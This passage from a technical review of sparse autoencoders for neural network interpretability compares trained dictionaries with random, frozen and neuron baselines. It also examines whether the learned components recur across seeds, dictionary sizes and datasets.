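| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that recovered almost none of the true atoms still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71%, so explained variance did not distinguish the one that recovered 43% of the true atoms from those that recovered 7–9%.

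Frequency explains much of the second result. The most common 9% of the atoms account for about 59% of all activations, so a dictionary can reproduce a large part of the embeddings with those alone. Nearly all the atoms the SAEs recovered were common. A dictionary for photographs could likewise have high explained variance but no components for rare objects such as monocles.

The first result is harder to explain. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the atoms. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active codes leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the test is also harder than it looks, because recovering 20 active concepts out of 3,200 takes roughly 20·log(160) ≈ 101 numbers by the rule of thumb from compressed sensing, and these embeddings had 100. This close to the minimum, a small difference between training rules might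 decide between complete success and complete failure.

The pattern was similar on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark in which concepts are correlated. The average cosine between a true direction and its best match was 0.64 for TopK with 20 active codes and 0.83 with 100. For the other three SAEs, the average was between 0.31 and 0.50, although they explained 77–89% of the variance.

### Partly random dictionaries for a real model

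Nobody knows the true atoms of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs in which some part stayed random. They used embeddings from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 components and about 160 active codes per text unit. They built three partly random versions:

- The *frozen decoder* has random atoms that never change. Training can adjust only the encoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each atom move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
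- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights. Training can adjust the atoms and the thresholds above which components become active.

The comparison applied four tests to all of them. One used explained variance to measure reconstruction quality. Another, the naming test, used 50 passages where a component was active and 50 randomly chosen passages where it was inactive, so guessing would score 0.5.

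In the third test, *sparse probing*, a k-sparse probe predicts a label, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story, from only the k components whose average codes differ most between passages with and without the label. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

In the causal editing test, researchers give the model a statement about Paris and replace some of the codes for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to select which ones. A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

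The table gives the results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one component | Probing, five components | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

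The average naming score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the components scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful components. The conclusion is reasonable, but "match" is too strong, because no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder did best at probing and worst at causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder did best at causal editing but lost the most with five-component probes.

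The gaps are also proportionally larger after subtracting the score for guessing. With five components, the trained SAE scored 0.349 above chance and the soft-frozen one 0.223, which is more than a third lower. Across all the settings Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-component probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

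Causal editing also has a baseline: an edit that changes nothing averages 0.5, because it scores 0 on the first rate and 1 on the second. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 and the frozen versions 0.48–0.52. These results provide little evidence about random atoms, because even the trained dictionaries hardly achieved an edit.

### What the frozen dictionaries rule out

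A cosine of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees. Let r be an atom's random starting direction and f the direction of a concept, at right angles to r. The atom

0.8·r + 0.6·f

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so training can align a soft-frozen atom strongly with almost any concept.

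Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within any atom's permitted range. This is correct, but an atom can be useful for representing a concept without reaching its direction.

This freedom raises the explained variance substantially. When the atoms were drawn evenly from all directions and then frozen, it was 0.430. (The frozen decoder in the table did better because its random atoms followed the overall spread of real embeddings.) Letting the atoms turn by up to 18 degrees raised explained variance to 0.691, and a limit of 37 degrees raised it to 0.785, which closes 84% of the gap to the fully trained SAE. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore closer to a trained dictionary with inaccurate atoms than to one that learned nothing.

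Even an explained variance of 0.430 is less impressive than it looks, because a rough calculation shows that random atoms should explain about 41% of the variance in embeddings with no structure. The 160 best matches out of 73,728 random directions have cosines of around 0.07 with a given embedding, and these small overlaps add up. For a dictionary of this size, explained variance is therefore informative only above about 0.4.

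Freezing the decoder prevents the atoms from being learned, but the encoder can still learn when each component should be active. Naming and probing use only the codes, so a component whose encoder detects sunglasses but whose atom is meaningless could pass both. It would fail only in a test that uses the atom, such as an ablation. This fits the frozen decoder's results, which were good for probing but barely above 0.5 for causal editing. Good naming and probing scores should therefore not count as evidence about an atom's direction.

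The frozen encoder computes its codes from random weighted sums of the embedding, so training can't teach a component to detect anything in particular. It is the most relevant baseline for naming, and most of its components had low naming scores. Naming scores therefore distinguish learned patterns of activity from random ones to a considerable extent, which is easy to miss from the soft-frozen result alone.

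For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs on four layers of CLIP by looking at images from several levels of activation. In two layers, some trained components showed clearer concepts than untrained ones, but in the other two, many were just as ambiguous. They didn't score the components, so this is only a first impression. Still, an untrained SAE is a better stand-in for a dictionary that learned nothing than any of the partly frozen ones. The label-matching and image-editing scores of Klotz and colleagues do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones.

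TopK did well on synthetic data but had no similar advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions also scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that these scores can't show how many of the true atoms a dictionary has found. If so, the scores don't support their inference that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data.

### Dictionaries for models with random weights

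Another control is to train the SAE as usual but randomise the model it describes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they replaced the models' weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version kept the learned input vector for each text unit, and another randomised those vectors too. They also tested Pythia with the weights it had before training.

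As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each text unit a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. Naming scores for this control were near chance, as they should be. But for the largest model, fuzzing scores were about as good with random weights as with trained ones. The gap between trained and random weights was larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that naming scores could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

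Naming scores also depended surprisingly little on the quality of the dictionary. For a one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only four active codes and twice as many components as dimensions reconstructed the embeddings much less accurately than the standard SAE, but its naming scores were similar.

Many components from random models respond to a single word or part of a word. One was active on "trainers", whether the word meant shoes or people, and another on "Stark" in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". Such patterns are easy to describe and predict, so they score well even though the model has learned nothing.

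Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each component's activation is spread over different text units. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one unit and rises as the activation spreads out. It increased in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if components there represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. Only the trained model had many components that were active on varied words and still had accurate names.

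A random network can produce sparse components because it passes on structure that is already in its input. If an input x is a sparse sum of atoms, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Only the atoms have changed, not the codes z. An SAE can then find components that are really in the embeddings but come from the data rather than from what the model learned. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with a nonlinear layer can also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in large models.

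An image network with random weights would probably still give dark and pale patches different embeddings. A component for "dark area over the eyes" might therefore appear even if the image model were untrained, but one that responded to sunglasses and not to ski goggles would be more surprising. Training a second dictionary on embeddings from a randomised copy of the model would show how much of a sunglasses component's performance such simple properties could explain. If the copy's best sunglasses component did nearly as well as the original's, the embeddings might still contain the concept, but there would be little reason to think the model had learned it.

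### The model's own neurons as a dictionary

Neurons are a more demanding baseline than random dictionaries because the model has learned them. In a transformer, the design behind most language models and many image models, each layer contains a block called an MLP. The MLP turns the embedding into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and converts the result into a vector that it adds to the embedding. Each number in the longer list corresponds to a neuron, and its value after the nonlinear function is the neuron's activation. Each neuron adds a fixed direction multiplied by its activation, so a layer's neurons work like a dictionary whose atoms are these directions and whose codes are the activations.

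Arora and colleagues showed that studying these neurons instead of the numbers in the block's output makes a large difference. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", with all other units fixed at their averages. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output numbers. With a better method for ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough to preserve nearly all of the behaviour, matching the performance of an SAE.

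### Goodfire's case for neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire has made the strongest claim for neurons. In its October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's neurons are already readable and that researchers misinterpreted the evidence for superposition. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception v1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. If this holds up, having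 too few neurons does not necessarily make them polysemantic.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses arise when a neuron extends its original role during training. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". This history explains why the responses share a neuron, but anyone using the neuron to detect one of them will still get the others. The percentages also depend on the cut-off for weak activations, because a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

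*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model sends each text unit through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were truly polysemantic.

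Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as the "eyewear" example showed, so this result doesn't rule out descriptions that are too broad. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

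### How many neurons a model needs

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each text unit, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models.

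Goodfire's measurement left one expert untouched because the model uses it for every token. When that expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. Neurons are therefore fairly sparse, but an explanation that includes hundreds of thousands of them per token is not simple, even if each one is clear.

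inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' selectivity came from the way the model sorts text among its experts. Grouping the same text units with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. Goodfire's model may be different, since its choice of expert depends much less on the word itself.

### Judging neurons by their output

Some neurons seem less confusing when judged by what they add instead of what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not include "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled,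 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

This evidence is about what neurons do to the output, so it is less useful to someone who wants a detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

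### What a learned dictionary can add

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives evidence for both sides. A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so it is a direct alternative to that MLP's neurons. Many of its components are copies of neurons. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, 58–83% of all activations came from components closely aligned with a single neuron.

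The other components often depended heavily on their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder, they had a median cosine of 0.48 with those directions, while the copies of neurons had moved almost completely away from theirs. With JumpReLU, however, most active components moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they resembled neurons. The training method may therefore affect how much of a dictionary stays near its random start.

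When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added one learned linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original ones than with a transcoder, although the reconstruction error was larger. Some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

On standard sparse probing tasks, neurons equalled or beat all eight transcoders tested. But a further experiment showed that a neuron can separate labelled examples almost perfectly without representing the concept, which is a reason to distrust such scores. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the neuron and the transcoder component that best predicted whether a passage contained the phrase. The neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet in the passage that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder component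 was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none.

So dictionaries have an advantage for specific concepts and for weaker activations. The strongest activations of a neuron were about as coherent as those of a transcoder component, but when the researchers sampled from the full range, neurons did clearly worse. A dictionary can also combine neurons into more specific components. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings become active in one layer, while the transcoder has components specific to red that mix two to four neurons each.

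The best reason to learn a dictionary for embeddings is that an embedding is a running total of what many neurons in many layers, and other parts of the network, have added, rather than a list of neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in this total but not in the neurons, partly because the total has far more to store and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This argument isn't yet backed by measurements, but if it is right, an embedding from CLIP or DINOv2 would still need a dictionary even if Goodfire is correct about neurons.

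For image models, the comparison between dictionaries and neurons is unsettled. Cammarata judged the neurons of a retrained classifier, while in experiments by Colin and colleagues, participants found dictionary directions clearer than neurons in two other classifiers. Some comparisons in image transformers seem to have used a weak baseline. The 768 "neurons" that Joseph and colleagues steered in CLIP were probably the numbers in the embedding, since the MLP in a network of that size has about four times as many neurons. A fairer test would score the MLP neurons of the last few layers on the same sunglasses labels as the dictionary, counting positive and negative activations separately.

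## Whether the same components return with another seed, size or dataset

An SAE starts training from random weights, and a number called the *seed* determines these weights. If a sunglasses component appears with one seed but not with another, it may depend as much on the seed as on the embeddings. Retraining with a new seed is easy, but deciding when components from two dictionaries count as the same is harder.

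### Matching components across dictionaries

A dictionary's components come in no particular order, so they have to be matched before two dictionaries can be compared. The simplest method pairs each component with the one in the other dictionary that has the highest cosine with it, but several components can then share a partner. The *Hungarian algorithm* prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. The choice of method seldom matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both on dictionaries for GPT-2, and the two sets of matched components overlapped by 98%.

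A pair usually counts as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7. Chance alone won't produce such a pair, because with 32,768 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the atom closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. But quite different components can still match. In the earlier example of absorption, one dictionary had the atom p for "dog" and the other had (p + q)/√2 for "poodle". Their cosine is 0.71, so a component for all dogs would match one that is active only on poodles.

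Comparing the codes on the same images shows the difference. Suppose 10% of photographs show dogs and 1% show poodles, and the dog and poodle components each have a code of 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The correlation between their codes is only 0.30. Such cases may be uncommon. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that, for pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the similarity of the atoms predicted the similarity of the codes well (R² = 0.87). The paper lowered the threshold to 0.4 for another model, Gemma. Because the threshold varies, percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

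Li combined atoms and codes in one measure for image models. It takes the difference between what two components add to the patch embeddings and divides its squared size by that of the first component's contribution:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the two atoms, ρ is the cosine of their codes across patches, and r is the overall size of the second component's codes relative to the first's. Li accepts a pair if the error is at most 0.25. With c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the codes follow exactly the same pattern (ρ = 1), so a pair that barely counts as a match elsewhere fails Li's test.

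Li also removed each component and its partner separately and compared the changes in the model's output on held-out images, with the same limit of 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the image model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had frozen random atoms, or when Li shuffled the partners. The error formula above predicted the wrong outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. A rule that used only directions, requiring a cosine of at least 0.96 between the atoms and at least 0.71 between the encoder weights, was wrong for up to 3.4%. A match at 0.7 therefore suggests that two components are related, but not that one can replace the other.

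### Another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 components on one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed and keeping the data in the same order. They counted a component as shared if matching by atoms and matching by encoder weights both paired it with the same component in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Two SAEs with different seeds shared only 42% of their components. For SAEs with 131,072 components trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's components appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

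One unmatched component responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its name had a detection score of 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only about 0.1. A single run therefore misses some components that people could easily interpret.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each component reappeared. On average, 75% of a dictionary's components had a match in another run. This test was easier than the one that gave 42%, because it compared only the atoms, and the dictionaries were half as large. The table shows how the result depends on the kind of SAE. "Stable" components are those that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and "unstable" components are those that reappeared in at most 5%.

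| SAE | Active codes | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones and that increasing the number of active codes reduced the overlap. Longer training helped, but in the main TopK setting the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion text units.

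Unstable components tend to matter less. They were active in 0.18% of text units, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their names more often referred to parts of words or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable components as stable ones, to make up for the difference in frequency, and still found a much smaller effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

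Frequency matters even more in a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained five BatchTopK SAEs, each with 4,096 components, on image and caption embeddings from SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP. After one-to-one matching, matched components from two dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of only 0.16. The average was 0.92 among the 512 components with the highest *energy*, meaning a component's average code over all inputs. These 512 accounted for about 99% of the total energy.

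These figures imply that the other 3,584 components average about 0.05 at most, no better than unrelated directions would score. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that rare, specific concepts change drastically between runs. That is probably true of some, but these components share only 1% of the energy, so many may hardly ever be active and may never have represented a concept. It would help to know the average for components that are rare but clearly in use, such as those active on one photograph in a thousand.

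When they increased the proportion of captions to images in the training data, more components for text appeared, but the highest-energy components stayed much the same. Someone with a single dictionary can therefore check whether a sunglasses component is in the high-energy group. If it isn't, finding out whether it returns requires a second run.

### Tying atoms to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared TopK SAEs for DINOv2 patches across four runs and found an average cosine of 0.54 between matched components. The second most important component for rabbits in one run had a cosine of only 0.58 with its match in another. Fel and colleagues argue that components differ between runs partly because they can point anywhere, including in directions where there are no embeddings.

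Their remedy is to make every atom a weighted average of real embeddings, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. DINOv2 produces hundreds of millions of patch embeddings for ImageNet, too many to learn a weight for each, so the method first reduces them to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. A relaxed version then adds a small correction e to each atom:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + e

The c's are the fixed cluster centres, and training adjusts the weights and the correction. With centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the atom (0.6, 0.4), but no allowed weights can give (−1, 0). The relaxed version raised the average cosine from 0.54 to 0.93, while explained variance barely changed (89.3% against 89.5%).

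Part of this gain may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres also start from the same dictionary. Li cites a critique by Brzozowski and Chung, who attribute the method's stability to its initialisation and to the metric used to score it. One could test this by starting a standard SAE from the same centres every time and measuring how much of the gain remains.

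Anchored atoms also did better in a separate test. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether a single component could detect a given object. Archetypal SAEs, which use anchored atoms, were right 94–96% of the time and standard SAEs 80–83%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, so the standard SAEs did poorly. However, the dictionaries had exactly as many components as there were objects, and nobody knows that number for real photographs.

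Anchoring also can't remove correlations in the data. If most sunglasses in a collection appear on beaches, the cluster centres near them will partly represent beaches, and so will the atoms anchored to those centres.

### Larger dictionaries

A new dictionary size is a bigger change than a new seed, because a larger dictionary has room for components that a smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues asked whether any size gives a *canonical* set of components, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further.

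A method called *stitching* tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding components to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the added component carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice. For GPT-2, components with a cosine below 0.7 to every component in the smaller dictionary generally improved the reconstruction. In a dictionary of 1,536 components, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest components in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3.

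To test whether atoms can be divided into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a large GPT-2 dictionary, treating each atom as if it were an embedding. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 atoms of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each original atom. It described the atom for Albert Einstein as a combination that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the names of the parts picked the right original atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

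This shows that large dictionaries contain atoms with a recognisable inner structure. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The unexplained variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case "Einstein" would be partly a concept of its own.

### The case for stable atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that embeddings do have one true set of atoms. They start by assuming that every embedding is exactly a sum of at most K atoms from a list of M, with no negative codes. Their uniqueness theorem adds two conditions:

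- The atoms must be distinct enough that no weighted combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. This makes it possible to recover the codes from the embedding.
- Every possible group of K atoms must occur together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely.

Suppose another dictionary with similarly distinct atoms also reproduces every embedding exactly. The theorem implies that some inputs will need at least K active codes, or at least 2K if the dictionary has fewer than M atoms. If it has M atoms and never uses more than K active codes, it must be the same dictionary, possibly in a different order.

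Peng, Kleinberg and Garg illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word saves a word whenever the two appear together. But to describe a tree on its own, the speaker has to invent a second word and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". A sidewalk on its own would require a third. With just "tree" and "sidewalk", the speaker can describe either object alone in one word. The ordinary words are therefore more efficient, provided that trees and sidewalks sometimes appear separately.

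The theorem doesn't show that real embeddings have this form, and its second condition is very strict. Dog and poodle violate it, because a poodle is never present without a dog. Another theorem covers such parent and child concepts, but it guarantees only that some component is active on the right inputs, because the direction of the child's atom is no longer unique.

Real dictionaries are also too small to contain every atom, and they reproduce embeddings only approximately. By the *recovery principle*, such a dictionary with room for m atoms will contain a close copy of every atom whose frequency (how often it is active) is well above the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most frequent. This requires nearly the lowest possible error, the right number of active codes, and data in which each atom often appears without any given other one. As the dictionary grows, it should keep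 the common atoms and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, m. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, that is about 64, ignoring a constant factor. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

### Tests on two text embedding models

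Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 components on 90 million texts. They used two models that turn a whole text into one embedding, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the 4,096-component dictionaries, 72.6% and 69.4% of the atoms had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Matching components by the correlation of their codes gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

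Dictionaries of 16,384 components were trained on five collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the components had a match in a dictionary from another collection. Directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds those with the most variance, matched in at most 15% of cases and mostly not at all. One of the five collections was the full set of texts, which overlaps with the others, so the higher figures may partly reflect shared data. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat. The centres of k-means clusters would probably recur too wherever two collections cover the same topics.

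The theory also predicts that a general concept that disappears through splitting will return in a still larger dictionary. This happened with words that begin with "a". With 512 components, one component covered the group, including 96% of the words beginning with "ab". With 2,048, the best component for "a" covered only 24% of the "ab" words, because a separate component covered most of them. With 131,072, a general component again covered most of the "ab" words (95%), alongside more specific components for "ab", "ap" and others.

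However, the larger dictionaries also had more active codes, up to 128 compared with 32 for the small ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries as many active codes as the large ones, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore depend more on the number of active codes than on dictionary size, which fits the earlier explanation that merging two atoms saves a code.

### How far the findings agree

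The 70% that persist and the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found are compatible because the two figures cover different parts of a dictionary. About 2,970 of the 4,096 Gemini atoms persisted, which is only 2.3% of the number of atoms in the largest dictionary. The other atoms in that dictionary could all change with another seed without affecting the 70% figure. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries with each other, so their figure includes all the rare components.

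The number of reproducible components can also rise while their share falls. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of 32,768 components were reproducible in one case (about 13,800) and 30% of 131,072 in another (about 39,300), although these come from different models. The Kempner result also fits, since only the components with the highest energy returned.

The effect of the number of active codes is harder to reconcile with the theory. Using more codes removed splitting in Peng and colleagues' work but made TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia less stable. Plausibly, each model has its own correct number, and a whole text needs more atoms than a single text unit. But nobody has an independent way to measure the correct number, so the theory can explain almost any effect of changing it.

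The two camps also disagree about which components are the basic ones. Leask and colleagues broke the atoms of a large dictionary into parts that resembled the atoms of a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, taking a component from their 4,096-atom dictionary that mixed mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and describing it as a combination of atoms from the 131,072-atom dictionary. Both decompositions work, so the fact that an atom can be broken into parts doesn't show which dictionary's atoms are basic.

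The larger dictionary seems better in one case, because its components overlap less. Among Gemini components for two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 components to 0.008 with 131,072. This suggests that the smaller dictionary's components still contained a shared "a" direction, which the larger dictionary had separated out. Nobody has run the same tests on image embeddings.

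### Concepts that vary continuously

Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, so an embedding that keeps similar hues close together may arrange them in a circle. A dictionary can cover this circle with many atoms, each for a short range of hues, but nothing determines where one range ends and the next begins.

Suppose one run places twelve atoms at equal distances around the hue circle, and a second run places twelve atoms halfway between them. Both dictionaries reconstruct hues equally well. The nearest atoms are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97, so they match easily. But if each component is active only on the hues nearest its atom, it shares half of its hues with its partner, and the correlation of their codes is about 0.45. Two namers might correctly label the partners "orange" and "yellowish orange".

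*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied *manifolds*, which are curves or surfaces on which a concept varies smoothly, in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours, temperatures, ages, years and days of the week each formed a manifold. Moving an embedding gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions gradually, so the model seems to use the curve.

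A dictionary could represent such a curve compactly, with a few components that span the space around it and are always active together, or tile it with many local components. The five kinds of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues tested did something in between and used many more components than the shape required. For calendar years, some components were active on a particular decade, while others were active on years with the same last digit. A person looking at any one of these components alone would probably not guess that they all belong to one ordered scale.

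Bhalla and colleagues suggest that instability across seeds can arise because several tilings of a curve are equally good. On a larger scale, Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that individual unstable components rarely returned, but together they occupied much the same part of the embedding space in every run. By a standard measure of dimension, that part covered about 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, so some of the overlap is unsurprising. In synthetic data with twenty atoms in a shared plane, SAEs also found the plane but not the individual atoms.

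It therefore makes more sense to compare groups of components for concepts such as head angle or hue. Bhalla and colleagues found that the cosine between components was a poor way to identify these groups, because components for neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions. Statistics on which components are active together, or almost never together, worked better. Peng and colleagues argue that stable components can also produce these curves if related components tend to be active on the same inputs. They recovered curves for dates and colours from small sets of components. Both accounts imply that looking at a single component can be misleading when the concept is continuous.

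### What recurrence proves

A component that returns with many seeds is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Naming tests can miss unstable components. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few components were stable, but automatic names could still score well.

Recurrence doesn't show where a component comes from. For example, the atom near the negative of the offset returned in all four standard SAEs that Costa and colleagues compared, apparently because of the architecture. A bias in the data can produce a component that recurs just as reliably. Suppose sunglasses have the direction s, beaches have the direction b at right angles to it, and every training photograph with sunglasses shows a beach. If there are few other beach pictures, the best atom is close to (s + b)/√2. Training will find this atom with every seed, and with larger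 dictionaries too. This is consistent with the theory of Peng and colleagues, which assumes data in which each atom often appears without the other.

A second dataset helps only if it lacks the same bias, and two collections of web photographs may well share it. Even if the second dataset lacks the bias and its dictionary learns s alone, the cosine between s and (s + b)/√2 is 0.71, which still counts as a match under the usual threshold. Comparing the codes of both components on near misses, such as empty beaches, would reveal the difference.

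A bias may also come from the model. If CLIP learned to represent sunglasses and beaches together, training the dictionary on new photographs won't separate them. The component would then describe CLIP correctly, but its name, "wears sunglasses", would be wrong.

A component can fail to return even if its concept is real. A second dictionary may have no room for a rare concept, and a hue may lie between two of the new atoms. Before discarding a sunglasses component that has no match in the new dictionary, one can check whether several new components together are active on the same held-out photographs.

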